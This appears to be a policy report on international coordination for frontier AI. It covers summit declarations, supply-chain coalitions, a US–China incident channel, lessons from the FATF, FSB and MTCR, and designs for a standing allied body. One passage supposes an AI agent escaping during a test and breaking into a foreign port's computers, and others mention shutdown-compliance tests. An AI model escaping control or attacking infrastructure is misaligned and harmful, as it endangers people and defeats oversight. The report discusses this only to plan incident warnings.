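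The Call relies on the network of testing institutes to make methods and results available to more countries. Of the six governments on both lists, only Canada and France belong to the network in their own right. Finland and the Netherlands are represented through the EU, while Bahrain and Norway are not represented. The network would need to do more for countries outside it, but it has no budget of its own.

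Two of its members did offer help. British prime minister Andy Burnham proposed using the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Japanese prime minister Sanae Takaichi cited the expertise of Japan's institute. Takaichi supported closer cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that countries could choose different ways to oversee models. Canada has since welcomed Burnham's plan to take AI safety to the G20, according to Elbalad News' *كارني يرحب بمبادرة رئيس الوزراء البريطاني لتعزيز التعاون الدولي بشأن الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

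### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States put its own effort into Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI developers need. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed its founding declaration in December 2025 with representatives of Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to the US-funded broadcaster VOA. The State Department said it wanted to reduce dependence on suppliers who could use their position to pressure other countries, and denied that the coalition was meant to isolate anyone.

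The EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined the coalition in June 2026, around the time of the Évian summit, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), a Swedish report that cited the Financial Times.

On 15 November, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The text calls AI "super intelligence" because Trump had ordered the US government to use that name, as The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains. The term does not limit the declaration to machines more intelligent than people.

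The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software and knowledge, as well as the materials and parts needed to produce them, so the agreement would cover the theft of a chip design. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, energy systems and computer networks that the supply chain depends on, so an attack on a port that ships chips would also be covered.

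The San Francisco Declaration is therefore mainly about protecting AI technology from theft, disruption and hostile control, whereas the Paris Call is about protecting people from AI models. A chip factory could meet every aim of the declaration and still supply a developer whose next model was dangerous.

The signatories planned to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security, VOA reported. This plan is the closest any of the new groups comes to aligning export controls, but the text published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) refers to cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies". Each government can keep its own rules on which chips need a licence and who may buy them, so cooperation could catch smugglers but not buyers who order legally from a more lenient country.

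The participants also proposed five working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

None of these groups is dedicated to testing frontier models, though the one on security and resilience might discuss how to protect model weights or respond to an AI-driven attack, depending on the mandate it receives. The groups were still proposals when the declaration was signed. If they start work, they will give Pax Silica a way to keep working between large meetings, which the Paris Call lacks.

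Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the declaration the following week, according to a Financial Times report cited by the Turkish broadcaster Anews. It is unclear whether they did. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands had already decided to join Pax Silica, but that did not automatically commit them to the declaration. The Dutch signature would be especially useful for export controls because ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

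None of the six governments that both official lists name as signatories of the Paris Call signed the San Francisco declaration. If the Dutch list is right, Japan and Britain signed both declarations. On either list, the United States joined only the San Francisco coalition, on supply chains, while France and Canada joined only the Paris coalition, on model safety.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

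China criticised the San Francisco Declaration. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups, according to VOA. But China was also talking to the United States about accidents.

After Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing calls the dialogue the China–US AI Dialogue. The channel was less complete than announced. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November. Senior officials still mostly contacted one another directly, sources told Reuters.

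The mechanism is meant to stop an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a national security crisis. Suppose an AI agent escapes during a test in California and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. Chinese officials would see an attack from the United States and might take it for a military operation. American officials could prevent retaliation by explaining quickly, if they knew about the escape and the Chinese believed them.

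Direct contact between senior officials might be enough in such a case, but it depends on those people being available and staying in office. A more reliable channel would need offices staffed at all hours, an agreed definition of a serious incident and a standard list of what each warning should include. Developers would also have to report accidents promptly to their own governments, so that each government could warn the other.

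Trump and Xi were due to meet on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said the two sides would use the talks there to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Other planned talks concerned the misuse of AI. Even if the leaders reached a clear agreement, officials would still have to set up the contact points and procedures.

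Sharing test methods would be harder than sharing a telephone number. The two governments could compare how they check whether a model follows instructions or obeys a shutdown command. They would be much more careful with tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, because the questions could help an attacker and the results could show each side what the other's models can do.

The channel would belong to two governments, so allies would not automatically hear what passed through it. If the same agent broke into a Japanese port, the Japanese government would have to rely on its own contacts in Washington for information. The channel does not require either side to settle whether China should join a wider body.

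### How the groups divide the four tasks

By December 2026, governments were handling frontier AI in at least six overlapping groups.

| Group | Testing models | Warning of incidents | Access to restricted models | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of testing institutes | Shared methods and past joint tests | Intention to exchange information | None | None |
| G7, including the Hiroshima process | Company reports; common methods under consideration | Finance exercises planned; high-level group under consideration | Trusted partners scheme discussed, with no agreed rules | None |
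| G20 | General support for measuring AI | None; Britain has proposed reporting for 2027 | None | None |
| Paris Call | Common framework promised | Early warning promised; a mechanism to be explored | None | None |
| Pax Silica | None | Possible role for the group on security and resilience | None | Cooperation on theft, smuggling and enforcement |
| US–China channel | Sharing of methods planned in November | Agreed in September but not operating in mid-November | None | None |

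Testing and incident warnings each appear in several groups. Some overlap is useful, because the groups have different members and one may make progress where another is stuck. France could include loss of control in the Paris Call without American consent. Pax Silica can discuss smuggling to China because China is not a member, and the United States and China can set up a channel without asking anyone else.

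The overlap becomes a problem if each group defines an incident differently. After a serious accident, OpenAI might have to report to the US government, answer questions from G7 officials and decide what it had to tell the other signatories of the Paris Call. Governments could receive several incomplete accounts of the same event. They could avoid some of this by using the same definition and reporting form in every group, without merging the groups.

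Pax Silica partly covers export controls, but there is no common list of restricted goods. No group of governments has agreed on rules for access to restricted models, so foreign organisations still depend on company programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The June shutdown increased European distrust of American dominance in AI, SecurityWeek reported. If another shutdown happened while a French hospital was using a restricted model to repair its systems, France would still have to negotiate with Anthropic and the US government after the hospital had lost access.

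## How earlier bodies became permanent without a founding treaty

The G7 has created lasting bodies without a treaty, such as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which looks for dangers in the world's financial system, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which restricts exports of missile parts. Several designs for a standing body on AI copy one of these bodies.

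### A task force that members kept renewing

At their Paris summit in July 1989, the G7 leaders planned to "convene a financial action task force" as one of their measures against illegal drugs. The task force would study how to stop criminals from laundering money through banks. According to the text published by The American Presidency Project, France would call the first meeting, other interested countries could take part, and the task force would report by April 1990.

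The report came out on time, on 19 April, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament. Experts from 15 countries had worked on it. Eight of those countries were outside the G7, including the banking centres of Switzerland and Luxembourg. Within a year of starting, the task force had agreed on 40 recommendations for detecting, preventing and punishing money laundering.

The leaders had asked for only one report, but the members kept the task force going by renewing its mandate for a few years at a time. In 2004 they extended it by eight years, the longest extension until then. They wanted stability after adding terrorist financing to its work, according to *FATF Renews Mandate* (2004) by BFSB, a Bahamian financial industry group. The next renewal ran until 2020 (FATF, *Ministers renew the mandate of the Financial Action Task Force until 2020*). In April 2019, ministers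 removed the end date, which they later described as a change from "a time-bound forum to a permanent body" (FATF, 2022). Ministers now meet every two years, most recently in April 2026, when they agreed to concentrate on fraud, according to Lokmat Times' *FATF Ministers reiterate commitment to tackle illicit finance through coordinated action* (2026).

The FATF still has no treaty. Its *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". But each member country promises to carry out the recommendations in full and to let the others publish an assessment of how well it has done so. The members decide by consensus in a plenary that meets at least three times a year.

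The OECD provides FATF's secretariat at its Paris headquarters, and FATF members pay for it. Each member pays the same basic fee plus a share based on the OECD's scale of contributions. The staff grew from three people to 50 in thirty years, according to FATF's own history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019). Members also lend officials to the secretariat.

Until 2020 the FATF changed its president every year, as the G7 does. Unlike a G7 presidency, a new FATF president had to propose priorities that fit the mandate, get the plenary to approve them, and let reviews already under way continue.

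### One review, from first visit to public listing

FATF members examine one another in mutual evaluations. France, Sweden and the United Kingdom volunteered for the first ones in 1991. A team of experts from other countries studies the laws of the member under review, visits the country and drafts a report. Governments across the FATF's wider network can comment on the draft, and the plenary then discusses and approves it. Governments have one more chance to challenge the report's quality before publication.

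The reviewers grade each country on technical compliance and effectiveness. For technical compliance, they check the country's laws and institutions against each of the 40 recommendations. For effectiveness, they judge whether the country achieves 11 results, including useful cooperation with foreign police and protection against criminals who hide behind companies. The FATF added the effectiveness grades in 2013, after earlier reviews found that many governments had passed the right laws but made little use of them.

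Bad grades lead to closer scrutiny. Under the rules in force in 2019, FATF members would take up a country's case if, for example, it failed or only partly met 20 or more of the recommendations, or scored "low" on at least six of the 11 results. They could then put the country on one of two public lists. The grey list is for countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under supervision. The blacklist is for those that have not cooperated, and in February 2021 only Iran and North Korea were on it.

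South Africa went through the whole process, although it was a member that had chaired the FATF in 2005–06. The 2019 evaluation raised concerns about law enforcement, the courts, records of who really owned companies, and "state capture", the control of public institutions by private interests, according to EWN's *FATF says SA has made significant progress in improving money laundering* (2025). In an October 2021 report, the FATF listed 12 shortcomings and concluded that the country's legal framework could not deal with the risks. South Africa did not fix all of them in time, and the plenary put it on the grey list in February 2023.

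According to the South African Treasury's *Treasury on South Africa South Africa exiting FATF greylist* (2025), the South African government agreed to an action plan with 22 items, and a team of reviewers checked its progress. The government had dealt with 20 of the items by early 2025, partly by amending its laws on money laundering and terrorist financing, according to IFC Review's *South Africa removed from FATF increased monitoring list* (2025). The FATF also found a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions of serious cases. After a final visit, the plenary took South Africa off the list in October 2025, together with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria (FATF, 2025). The process took about six years, including 32 months on the list.

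### What a listing costs

When the FATF grey-lists a country, banks may drop customers there to avoid the cost of extra checks, although the FATF cannot order them to do so. Investors may treat the listing as a warning and put their money elsewhere.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated the cost using quarterly data from 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They had to separate the effect of a listing from everything else that moves capital, such as American interest rates, a country's credit rating and its economic growth. Their model was:

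y = αd + x′β + μ + ε

Here y is the capital flow as a share of GDP, d marks a grey-listing, x is the set of other influences, μ is the country's usual level and ε is the unexplained remainder. They wanted to estimate α, the effect of the listing. Because they had too many possible influences to include them all reliably, they used the lasso, a technique that penalises large weights and so reduces those of unimportant variables to zero.

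One study found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0 per cent of GDP, investment in shares and bonds by 2.9 per cent, and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6 per cent. These three figures add up to 9.5 per cent, not 7.6, so the exact total is somewhat uncertain. Several earlier studies had found little or no effect.

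A newer estimate is much smaller. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, put the fall in banking and capital inflows at 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They also compared flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Their estimate is smaller partly because they tried to measure only the effect of the formal listing, leaving out what banks had already done in anticipation. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

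Both papers support the view that grey-listing hurts countries, which gives their governments a reason to reform. By February 2019 the FATF had publicly identified 69 countries, and 44 of them had made enough changes to leave the process.

It is less certain that the reforms reduce crime. Lagarda and Verastegui stressed that their results did not show a fall in money laundering, and they cited critics who think listing traps poorer countries in superficial compliance. After thirty years of work, the FATF's own grades showed that 44 per cent of the countries assessed were doing badly at stopping criminals from hiding behind companies, and none was doing very well.

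### From a G7 forum to the Financial Stability Board

In 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, the G7 created the Financial Stability Forum, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators could discuss cross-border risks. The forum did not prevent the much larger crisis of 2008, but governments kept it and gave it more to do.

The G20 leaders agreed in April 2009 to relaunch the Financial Stability Forum as the Financial Stability Board, with more members, a broader mandate and a stronger organisation, according to The Global Treasurer's *G20 Endorses FSB's Charter to Promote Financial Stability* (2009). The new members included China, India and Brazil. The leaders endorsed the board's charter five months later, at their Pittsburgh summit in September.

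The Financial Stability Board coordinates national authorities and the international bodies that write financial standards. Under its original charter, countries with larger economies and financial markets could have more seats in the plenary, but every member country had at least one. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks, houses the board's secretariat and provides most of its resources. It also housed the board's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum.

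The G20 leaders decided at Cannes in 2011 that the board needed a lasting organisational basis, and endorsed a revised charter the following June (FSB, 2012). In January 2013 the board's plenary met in Zurich and adopted articles that made the board an association under Swiss law. It could now sign contracts and hold money in its own name, as a treaty organisation can. Its decisions still had no legal force, and members could withdraw from any that conflicted with their own law or policy (FSB, 2013).

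### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The MTCR has lasted with much less organisation. The United States negotiated it with the other six G7 countries between 1983 and 1987, and they announced it on 16 April 1987, according to Clingendael's *The MTCR at 30* (2017). It has no secretariat, but the French foreign ministry is a point of contact and distributes the papers.

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) share guidelines and a control list called the annex. The most tightly controlled items are complete rockets and major parts for missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer*, each government considers requests to export listed items case by case and should show restraint. The guidelines completely ban only the export of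 factories or equipment for producing the most sensitive items.

Each member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) applies the regime's guidelines through its own law. For example, the American export regulations, reproduced by FindLaw, define the MTCR as a "policy statement" among seven countries and refer to its control list. An American company that ships a listed part without a licence can therefore break American law, even though the United States has no international legal duty to control that part. The members hold a plenary once a year and meet monthly in Paris, where they exchange information about export licences (MTCR). They change the list by consensus.

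It is hard to tell how much the regime slowed missile programmes. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq gave up a joint missile, the Condor II, in the years after 1987, as parts became harder to buy. But American pressure, lack of money and the 1991 Gulf War also affected their decisions. North Korea, which never joined, built long-range missiles and sold missile technology to Iran and Pakistan. The controls probably made missiles more expensive to build for countries that depended on suppliers in member states, but had much less effect where a seller outside the group was willing to help.

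The United States backs the regime's rules with a law allowing sanctions on countries that export restricted items, and has used it against China, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017). Nobody has similar power over the United States. When Washington loosened its own drone export policy, critics said this might weaken the regime, but the other members could not stop it (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation).

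In 2022 one member, Russia, invaded another, Ukraine. That December the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2022) concluded that the invasion had made consensus even harder to reach and that the regime needed reform. The MTCR still exists, but its members may not be able to agree on how to keep it up to date.

| Feature | FATF | FSB | MTCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing mandate | Temporary until 2019, open-ended since | Charter since 2009 | Guidelines since 1987 |
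| Secretariat | Staff at the OECD | Staff at the Bank for International Settlements | None |
| Budget | Contributions from members | Mostly from the host | None |
| Membership rule | Existing members decide | Existing members decide | Existing members decide |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| Follow-up | Published reviews and public lists | Reviews by other members | Exchange of information on licences |

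### What would carry over to AI

These bodies all survived, so their history can show what may have helped but not what guarantees success. GPAI also had written rules and staff at the OECD, but it did not last as a separate body.

Borrowing a host would be the easiest practice to copy. The OECD already runs the Hiroshima reporting system, and it could give a new AI body offices and staff without deciding its policy. Even China, India and Russia, which are outside the OECD, might accept it as a host. All three joined the FATF, which organises its reviews from the OECD's headquarters, and a Chinese official became its president in 2019. They probably accepted these reviews because they had a say in approving them.

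But FATF reviews end in public reports, and some results from tests of unreleased AI models would be too dangerous to publish. National institutes would probably have to keep those results themselves. The host could still manage the common standards, the schedule and anything safe to publish.

A narrow task is harder to define for AI. The G7 asked the FATF to study money laundering, and the FATF produced recommendations within a year. The MTCR's members could agree on a threshold because engineers can estimate a missile's range and payload from its design. Testers have to discover what an AI model can do. Their results depend partly on how they test it, so the shared thresholds discussed at Seoul are harder to set.

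AI also changes faster than these bodies usually work. The FATF studied the risks of virtual currencies in 2014 but didn't amend its standards to cover them until 2018. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, it agreed on recommendations against terrorist financing within a few months. So members can agree quickly when they all see the same emergency, but an AI body would also need to act quickly when there isn't one. Governments could agree on a lasting duty, such as testing every frontier model for its ability to help make weapons, and let specialists revise the tests without a new political decision each time.

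Using national law is the most promising mechanism, because the FATF also had to get information from private firms. Banks see suspicious payments before governments do. By 1994, 19 FATF members required banks to report them, and in 1996 the FATF made this part of its standards. Each member country now has a financial intelligence unit, an office that receives and analyses the reports and can work with its counterparts abroad. Countries could similarly require AI developers to report serious incidents to a national office, which would warn its counterparts in other countries. This would fill the gap that the Paris Call left on early warning.

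The weakness of this plan is that most leading AI developers are in the United States. Large banks operate from New York, London, Frankfurt, Tokyo and many other cities, so several governments could start enforcing the FATF's rules on important firms. If the United States did not require AI developers to report incidents, laws in the other G7 countries would not cover much of the industry. Those governments could set conditions for selling models in their own markets, but they might learn little about accidents during training in California.

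American leadership could help start a body, as it did with the MTCR, but it would also leave the other members exposed if the US government changed its policy. A body like the MTCR could not have prevented the American directive of June 2026.

Public grading would work better for governments than for individual AI models. South Africa's review took more than three years to end in a listing, and any model examined at the start would be out of date by then. But reviewers could use the same method to check whether a country has a competent testing institute, requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. These policies and institutions change slowly enough for a review every few years to be useful.

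A bad grade would hurt only if somebody acted on it. The FATF can rely on banks to do so because they have their own reasons to avoid risky countries, but customers might not be able to give up American AI models if they had no good substitute. The evidence from grey-listing also does not show whether grades could influence a powerful country. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and none of the 19 places on the grey list in February 2021 belonged to the G20.

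Both financial bodies expanded after a crisis, but each already existed when the crisis came. The FATF had recommendations, reviewers and regular meetings before 2001, and the Financial Stability Forum had been meeting for almost a decade before 2008. Governments could therefore expand a body they knew instead of designing a new one in a hurry. They had nothing comparable for AI when the incidents of 2026 happened. Even a small body that only collected incident reports would give governments something to build on after a worse accident.

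A crisis can also divide members, as the war in Ukraine did in the MTCR. If an American model caused serious damage in Europe or Asia, the United States might share more information to reassure its allies, or it might restrict access and say less. A body would be more useful then if its members had already agreed on what they must tell one another.

### Rules made by a few countries

The FATF began with 16 members: 15 countries and the European Commission. Its recommendations now apply in more than 200 countries and territories, most of which had no part in writing the original ones. Some came under pressure before they had a vote. In 2000 the FATF put 15 countries and territories on its first list of uncooperative jurisdictions. The G7 finance ministers then coordinated warnings to their own banks, according to *News Release 2001-062* (2001).

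This complaint has come from inside the G7 as well as outside. When the Financial Stability Forum was new, Canadian finance minister Paul Martin said it was unreasonable to expect governments to obey rules "forced" on them by a process they had taken no part in. The New Rules for Global Finance Coalition's *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013* quoted him in support of opening the FSB to many more countries. By then the FSB had set up regional groups to consult non-member countries, but the report treated consultation as insufficient in the long term.

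Defenders of these bodies can reply that membership widened. Russia and Israel were on the Financial Action Task Force's (FATF) 2000 list of non-cooperative countries, and both later joined after carrying out reforms. By 2019 the FATF had 38 members, including Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Mexico and South Africa. Nine regional bodies also take part in its plenaries, and their members can comment on draft reviews. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) grew from seven countries to 35. Other countries follow its guidelines without joining, and China has agreed to apply them while its application remains under review, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US organisation.

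This defence is reasonable but partial. New members had to accept the existing rules before they could help change them, and most countries in the FATF's network still have no vote of their own in its plenary. Membership also widened slowly. China joined about 17 years after the FATF began, and Israel joined 18 years after the FATF first listed it. Frontier AI could change radically in that time. An AI body that wanted other countries to follow its rules would do better to let them comment on the first draft, even if a small group made the final decision.

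## Options for a standing allied body on frontier AI

Governments could found a standing body on frontier AI without a treaty, but they would have to agree on its task, host, staff and funding, and on how it makes decisions, protects secrets and checks that members keep their promises. These choices depend on one another. For example, a body that only compares safety standards can publish nearly everything and wait for consensus, while one that warns governments about dangerous models needs staff on call at night, secure communications and permission to act before its members have voted.

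### What the founders must settle

The cost of a standing body would depend mostly on its task. Brookings estimates that a new international body would cost five to seven million dollars a year, enough for a small staff to run a reporting system, keep records and organise reviews. A body that tested models itself would need a budget closer to that of Britain's AI Security Institute, about 80 million dollars. Founders could save money by leaving the tests to national institutes and giving the joint body the work that no country can do alone, such as agreeing on methods and passing on warnings.

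The host provides offices, a payroll and sometimes legal protection. The OECD and the Bank for International Settlements already host other bodies. A national institute, like the British one that hosts the International AI Safety Report, could do it more quickly, but then one government could close the body by cutting its own budget.

Staff can be permanent or on loan from members. Officials on loan bring security clearances and contacts in their own governments, but they leave after a few years. Permanent staff can keep track of what members promised under earlier presidencies. A small body would probably benefit from having both.

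The cost is modest. If ten members split an annual budget of $6 million equally, each would pay $600,000. AI developers could easily cover the whole budget, but they would then be funding the body that checks them.

Members could set different rules for different decisions. They could require consensus for the budget and for admitting new members, but let any one member call an emergency meeting and let staff send out warnings without a vote. Two procedures can speed up consensus. Under a silence procedure, a draft takes effect unless somebody objects by a deadline. Under reverse consensus, a proposal passes unless every member opposes it. The World Trade Organization uses this rule to adopt the rulings of its dispute panels.

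Secrecy is harder for AI than for most subjects, because a warning may contain intelligence from a government, trade secrets from a developer and instructions that would help an attacker. Intelligence services usually let the government that supplied a secret decide who else may see it. Cybersecurity teams use colour labels to show who may see what they share, from red (named recipients only) to clear (the public). An AI body could use both methods. For example, it might tell every member that a certain model can attack the software in water plants, but send the technical details only to the people who can fix the problem.

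Two governments normally need a security agreement before they can legally exchange classified papers, so a group of ten countries could need as many as 45 agreements, one for each pair. One missing agreement could keep a test result from a member that needs it.

Follow-up can start with a public list of who promised what and by when. Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies, undertook in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track progress on past and future AI summit commitments. An outside group can embarrass a government that breaks a promise, but it cannot see confidential tests or demand an explanation. Reviewers appointed by the body's members could do both if those members allowed it.

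### Five documents that can replace a treaty

Governments can put these choices in writing in several ways, and most lasting bodies have used more than one:

- A leaders' statement creates the body and gives it a task. Leaders can agree to one in a day and can state that the mandate continues until they end it, but their successors can still ignore it.
- A charter sets out the members, the decision rule and the duties of the staff. It has no legal force, but it gives members an agreed text to point to in a dispute.
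- Memoranda between agencies allow testing institutes or cybersecurity centres to exchange results and staff. The agencies can sign them without waiting for a summit, and can also withdraw.
- A host agreement provides offices, employment contracts and any legal protection the host can offer. GPAI nearly lost its secretariat because its agreement had a fixed end date, so a new body would want automatic renewal.
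- Multi-year pledges let the staff plan ahead. They remain uncertain because most parliaments vote money each year. The US aid agency that had pledged money for the testing network's research closed the following year.

### A permanent G7 working group

The quickest design would be a G7 working group whose mandate continued when the presidency changed. The digital ministers came close to this in October 2026, when they listed a high-level group on frontier AI among their options. 春夏冬 reported that they thought the G7 had a particular role as a place for like-minded countries to coordinate on the security of these models. They also wanted to build on existing work, including that of the international standards organisations.

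This cautious approach suits Japan, which started the Hiroshima process and can offer it as an existing framework. 春夏冬 argued that if the G7 designed a new institution, members would begin by competing over its structure and leadership. Even for a working group, each government would first have to decide which official spoke for all its ministries, because the G7's existing groups on the subject answer to different ones.

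A leaders' statement would be enough to found the group. To make it less dependent on the presidency, the leaders could appoint two chairs from different countries with overlapping two-year terms. Members' officials would do the work, so the group would need almost no budget. Members' cybersecurity agencies and testing institutes could sign memoranda on what they would share.

The main objection is that a future host could stop calling meetings. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027 and has used its G20 presidency to argue against new AI bodies. But hosts keep groups that their officials find useful. The G7's cyber expert group for finance has worked since 2015, through at least one presidency of every member. It had an easier start, though, because financial regulators in all seven countries want to prevent the same banking crisis, while on AI one member controls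 most of the models.

Critics could also object that the G7 already has four groups working on parts of the problem. A fifth group would duplicate their work if it hired its own experts on banks or software flaws. It would be more useful as a small meeting of people from the other four, with authority to decide who leads in an emergency.

### A unit at the OECD

The G7 ministers took a step towards an OECD-based design in May 2026. They said the French presidency would start talks with the OECD, the testing network and others on making methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. A permanent unit could take over this task from the presidency, keep a common incident form, collect reports from national offices, and organise joint tests for the institutes to carry out.

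The OECD's governing council could create the unit. The participating countries, which would not all have to be OECD members, could adopt a charter and pledge several years of funding.

Velasco and colleagues warned that the choice of host can reduce trust among countries outside the host organisation, such as China in the case of the OECD. They added that the OECD's support for the G20 has been controversial. Countries outside the OECD might suspect its staff of favouring members, while the United States might refuse to send sensitive material to an office that serves dozens of governments.

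Founders could address the first concern by copying the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which makes decisions in its own plenary, and the second by leaving secret results with the national institutes. The need for consensus would still slow new rules and changes to the programme of work, but it would matter less for routine work, because staff would not need a new decision each time a company sent in a report.

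### A secretariat for the AI summits

The most detailed published plan is for the AI summits. Velasco and colleagues set it out in a January 2025 policy memo for the Oxford Martin School, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Its 30 authors included Henry de Zoete, who had led Britain's preparations for the Bletchley Park summit, and researchers from Google DeepMind and Chinese institutions. Not all 30 agreed with every recommendation.

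Most international organisations are founded before they hold summits, but an organisation based on the AI summits would have to grow out of existing meetings. Velasco and colleagues thought this would keep costs low at the start but might lead to harder negotiations later. They also thought sustained political support mattered more than any particular structure, and that rigid rules could drive away the leaders whose attention had made the first summits work.

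They therefore chose a small permanent secretariat that would work with people appointed by each summit's host and could expand if its workload grew. This was the middle of three options. The lightest was to leave everything to the host, perhaps with help from the previous and next hosts, and the heaviest was an independent organisation with its own staff and funding.

The summits would have two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI and would be for countries chosen by published criteria, such as whether they have leading developers, expert staff or relevant laws. The authors suggested 15 countries and the European Union:

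- Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan
- China, India, Singapore and South Korea
- the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates
- the United Kingdom and the United States

The leading AI companies would take part too, possibly as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover how AI could serve the public. The proposal calls for governments to concentrate on Track 1 when they negotiate political declarations.

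For hosting, the paper compares a fixed rotation, competitive bids, turns by region and joint hosts. It recommends that regions take turns and that Track 1 countries within each region bid, with the host chosen two years in advance. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together. This idea comes partly from the European Union, where three successive presidencies agree on an 18-month programme.

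A committee of Track 1 members would keep a multi-year plan and set the Track 1 agenda, and the host would choose the subjects for Track 2. But hosts would also keep "final authority over their summit's deliverables", so a host that disliked the committee's proposals on dangerous models could discuss them and then leave them out of the final declaration.

The summits would take place once a year, with a meeting of ministers and specialists in between. At this smaller meeting, the Track 1 countries would review earlier promises, discuss the latest scientific findings and prepare proposals for the leaders. The plan also included regular contact with the UN and the testing network.

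Velasco and colleagues asked governments to name the next three hosts and begin setting up a secretariat within six months, and to agree on rules for participation and a standard handover between hosts within a year. When they returned to these proposals in July 2026, governments had adopted little of the plan.

| Element | Proposal of January 2025 | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Regions take turns; countries bid two years ahead | Hosts named up to 2028, after volunteering |
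| Secretariat | Small permanent team plus the host's staff | Improvised by each host |
| Participation | Two tracks, one for a core group | No separate core track at New Delhi |
| Agenda | Plan for several years, set by a core committee | Set by each host |
| Frequency | Yearly, with a technical meeting in between | 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva; authors still asking for technical meetings |
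| Other forums | Regular contact with the UN and testing network | Separate UN dialogue under way; no standing arrangement in the New Delhi text |

The plan has been followed most closely on hosting. India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have all come forward as hosts, although the last two did so only in February 2026, seven months after the memo's deadline. The Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit before hosting its own, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026), just as India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting. Co-chairing gives the next host a year's experience, but it does not preserve anything from the host before last.

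Velasco also suggested working groups that would continue between summits and could be merged or closed as AI changed. These groups might be the easiest part of the plan to start with. At Geneva, Switzerland and the Emirates could set up a group on thresholds for dangerous capabilities and ask it to report to the 2028 summit. The hosts could create the secretariat through a joint statement, a host agreement could give it an office, and willing governments could pledge its first three years of funding.

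The summits would have to compete with the UN for ministers' time. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva in July 2026. The second is due in May 2027, according to NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), about a month before the Swiss summit. Supporters of the Oxford paper could reply that the summits were the only major forum devoted to the most capable models. That was true of Bletchley Park, but it will be a good reason for a permanent secretariat only if future hosts focus on those models again.

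People also disagree about who should take part. Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* agreed that the lack of a secretariat or governing framework was a problem. But the initiative, whose members include companies and human rights groups, wanted "mingled tracks" in which civil society deliberates alongside governments and companies. Track 1 would keep most civil society groups out of the discussions on frontier AI. A compromise would be to let them comment on its proposals, publish the replies, and close only the sessions that deal with secrets.

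### Standards and reviews, as in finance

At the Évian lunch in June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a forum to set common standards for testing models. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reports that Canadian prime minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. Semafor heard about the comparison from an OpenAI official, so the account may overstate Carney's enthusiasm for the company's idea.

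Such a body would write standards for both governments and developers, including rules for protecting model weights, and would review its members much as the FATF does.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) urged leaders to take up the executives' offer, but to make the standards enforceable and let governments and civil society help write them. Without a treaty, enforcement would have to come through national law. A government could, for example, buy AI systems only from developers that had passed an outside test, or fine a developer that hid an incident.

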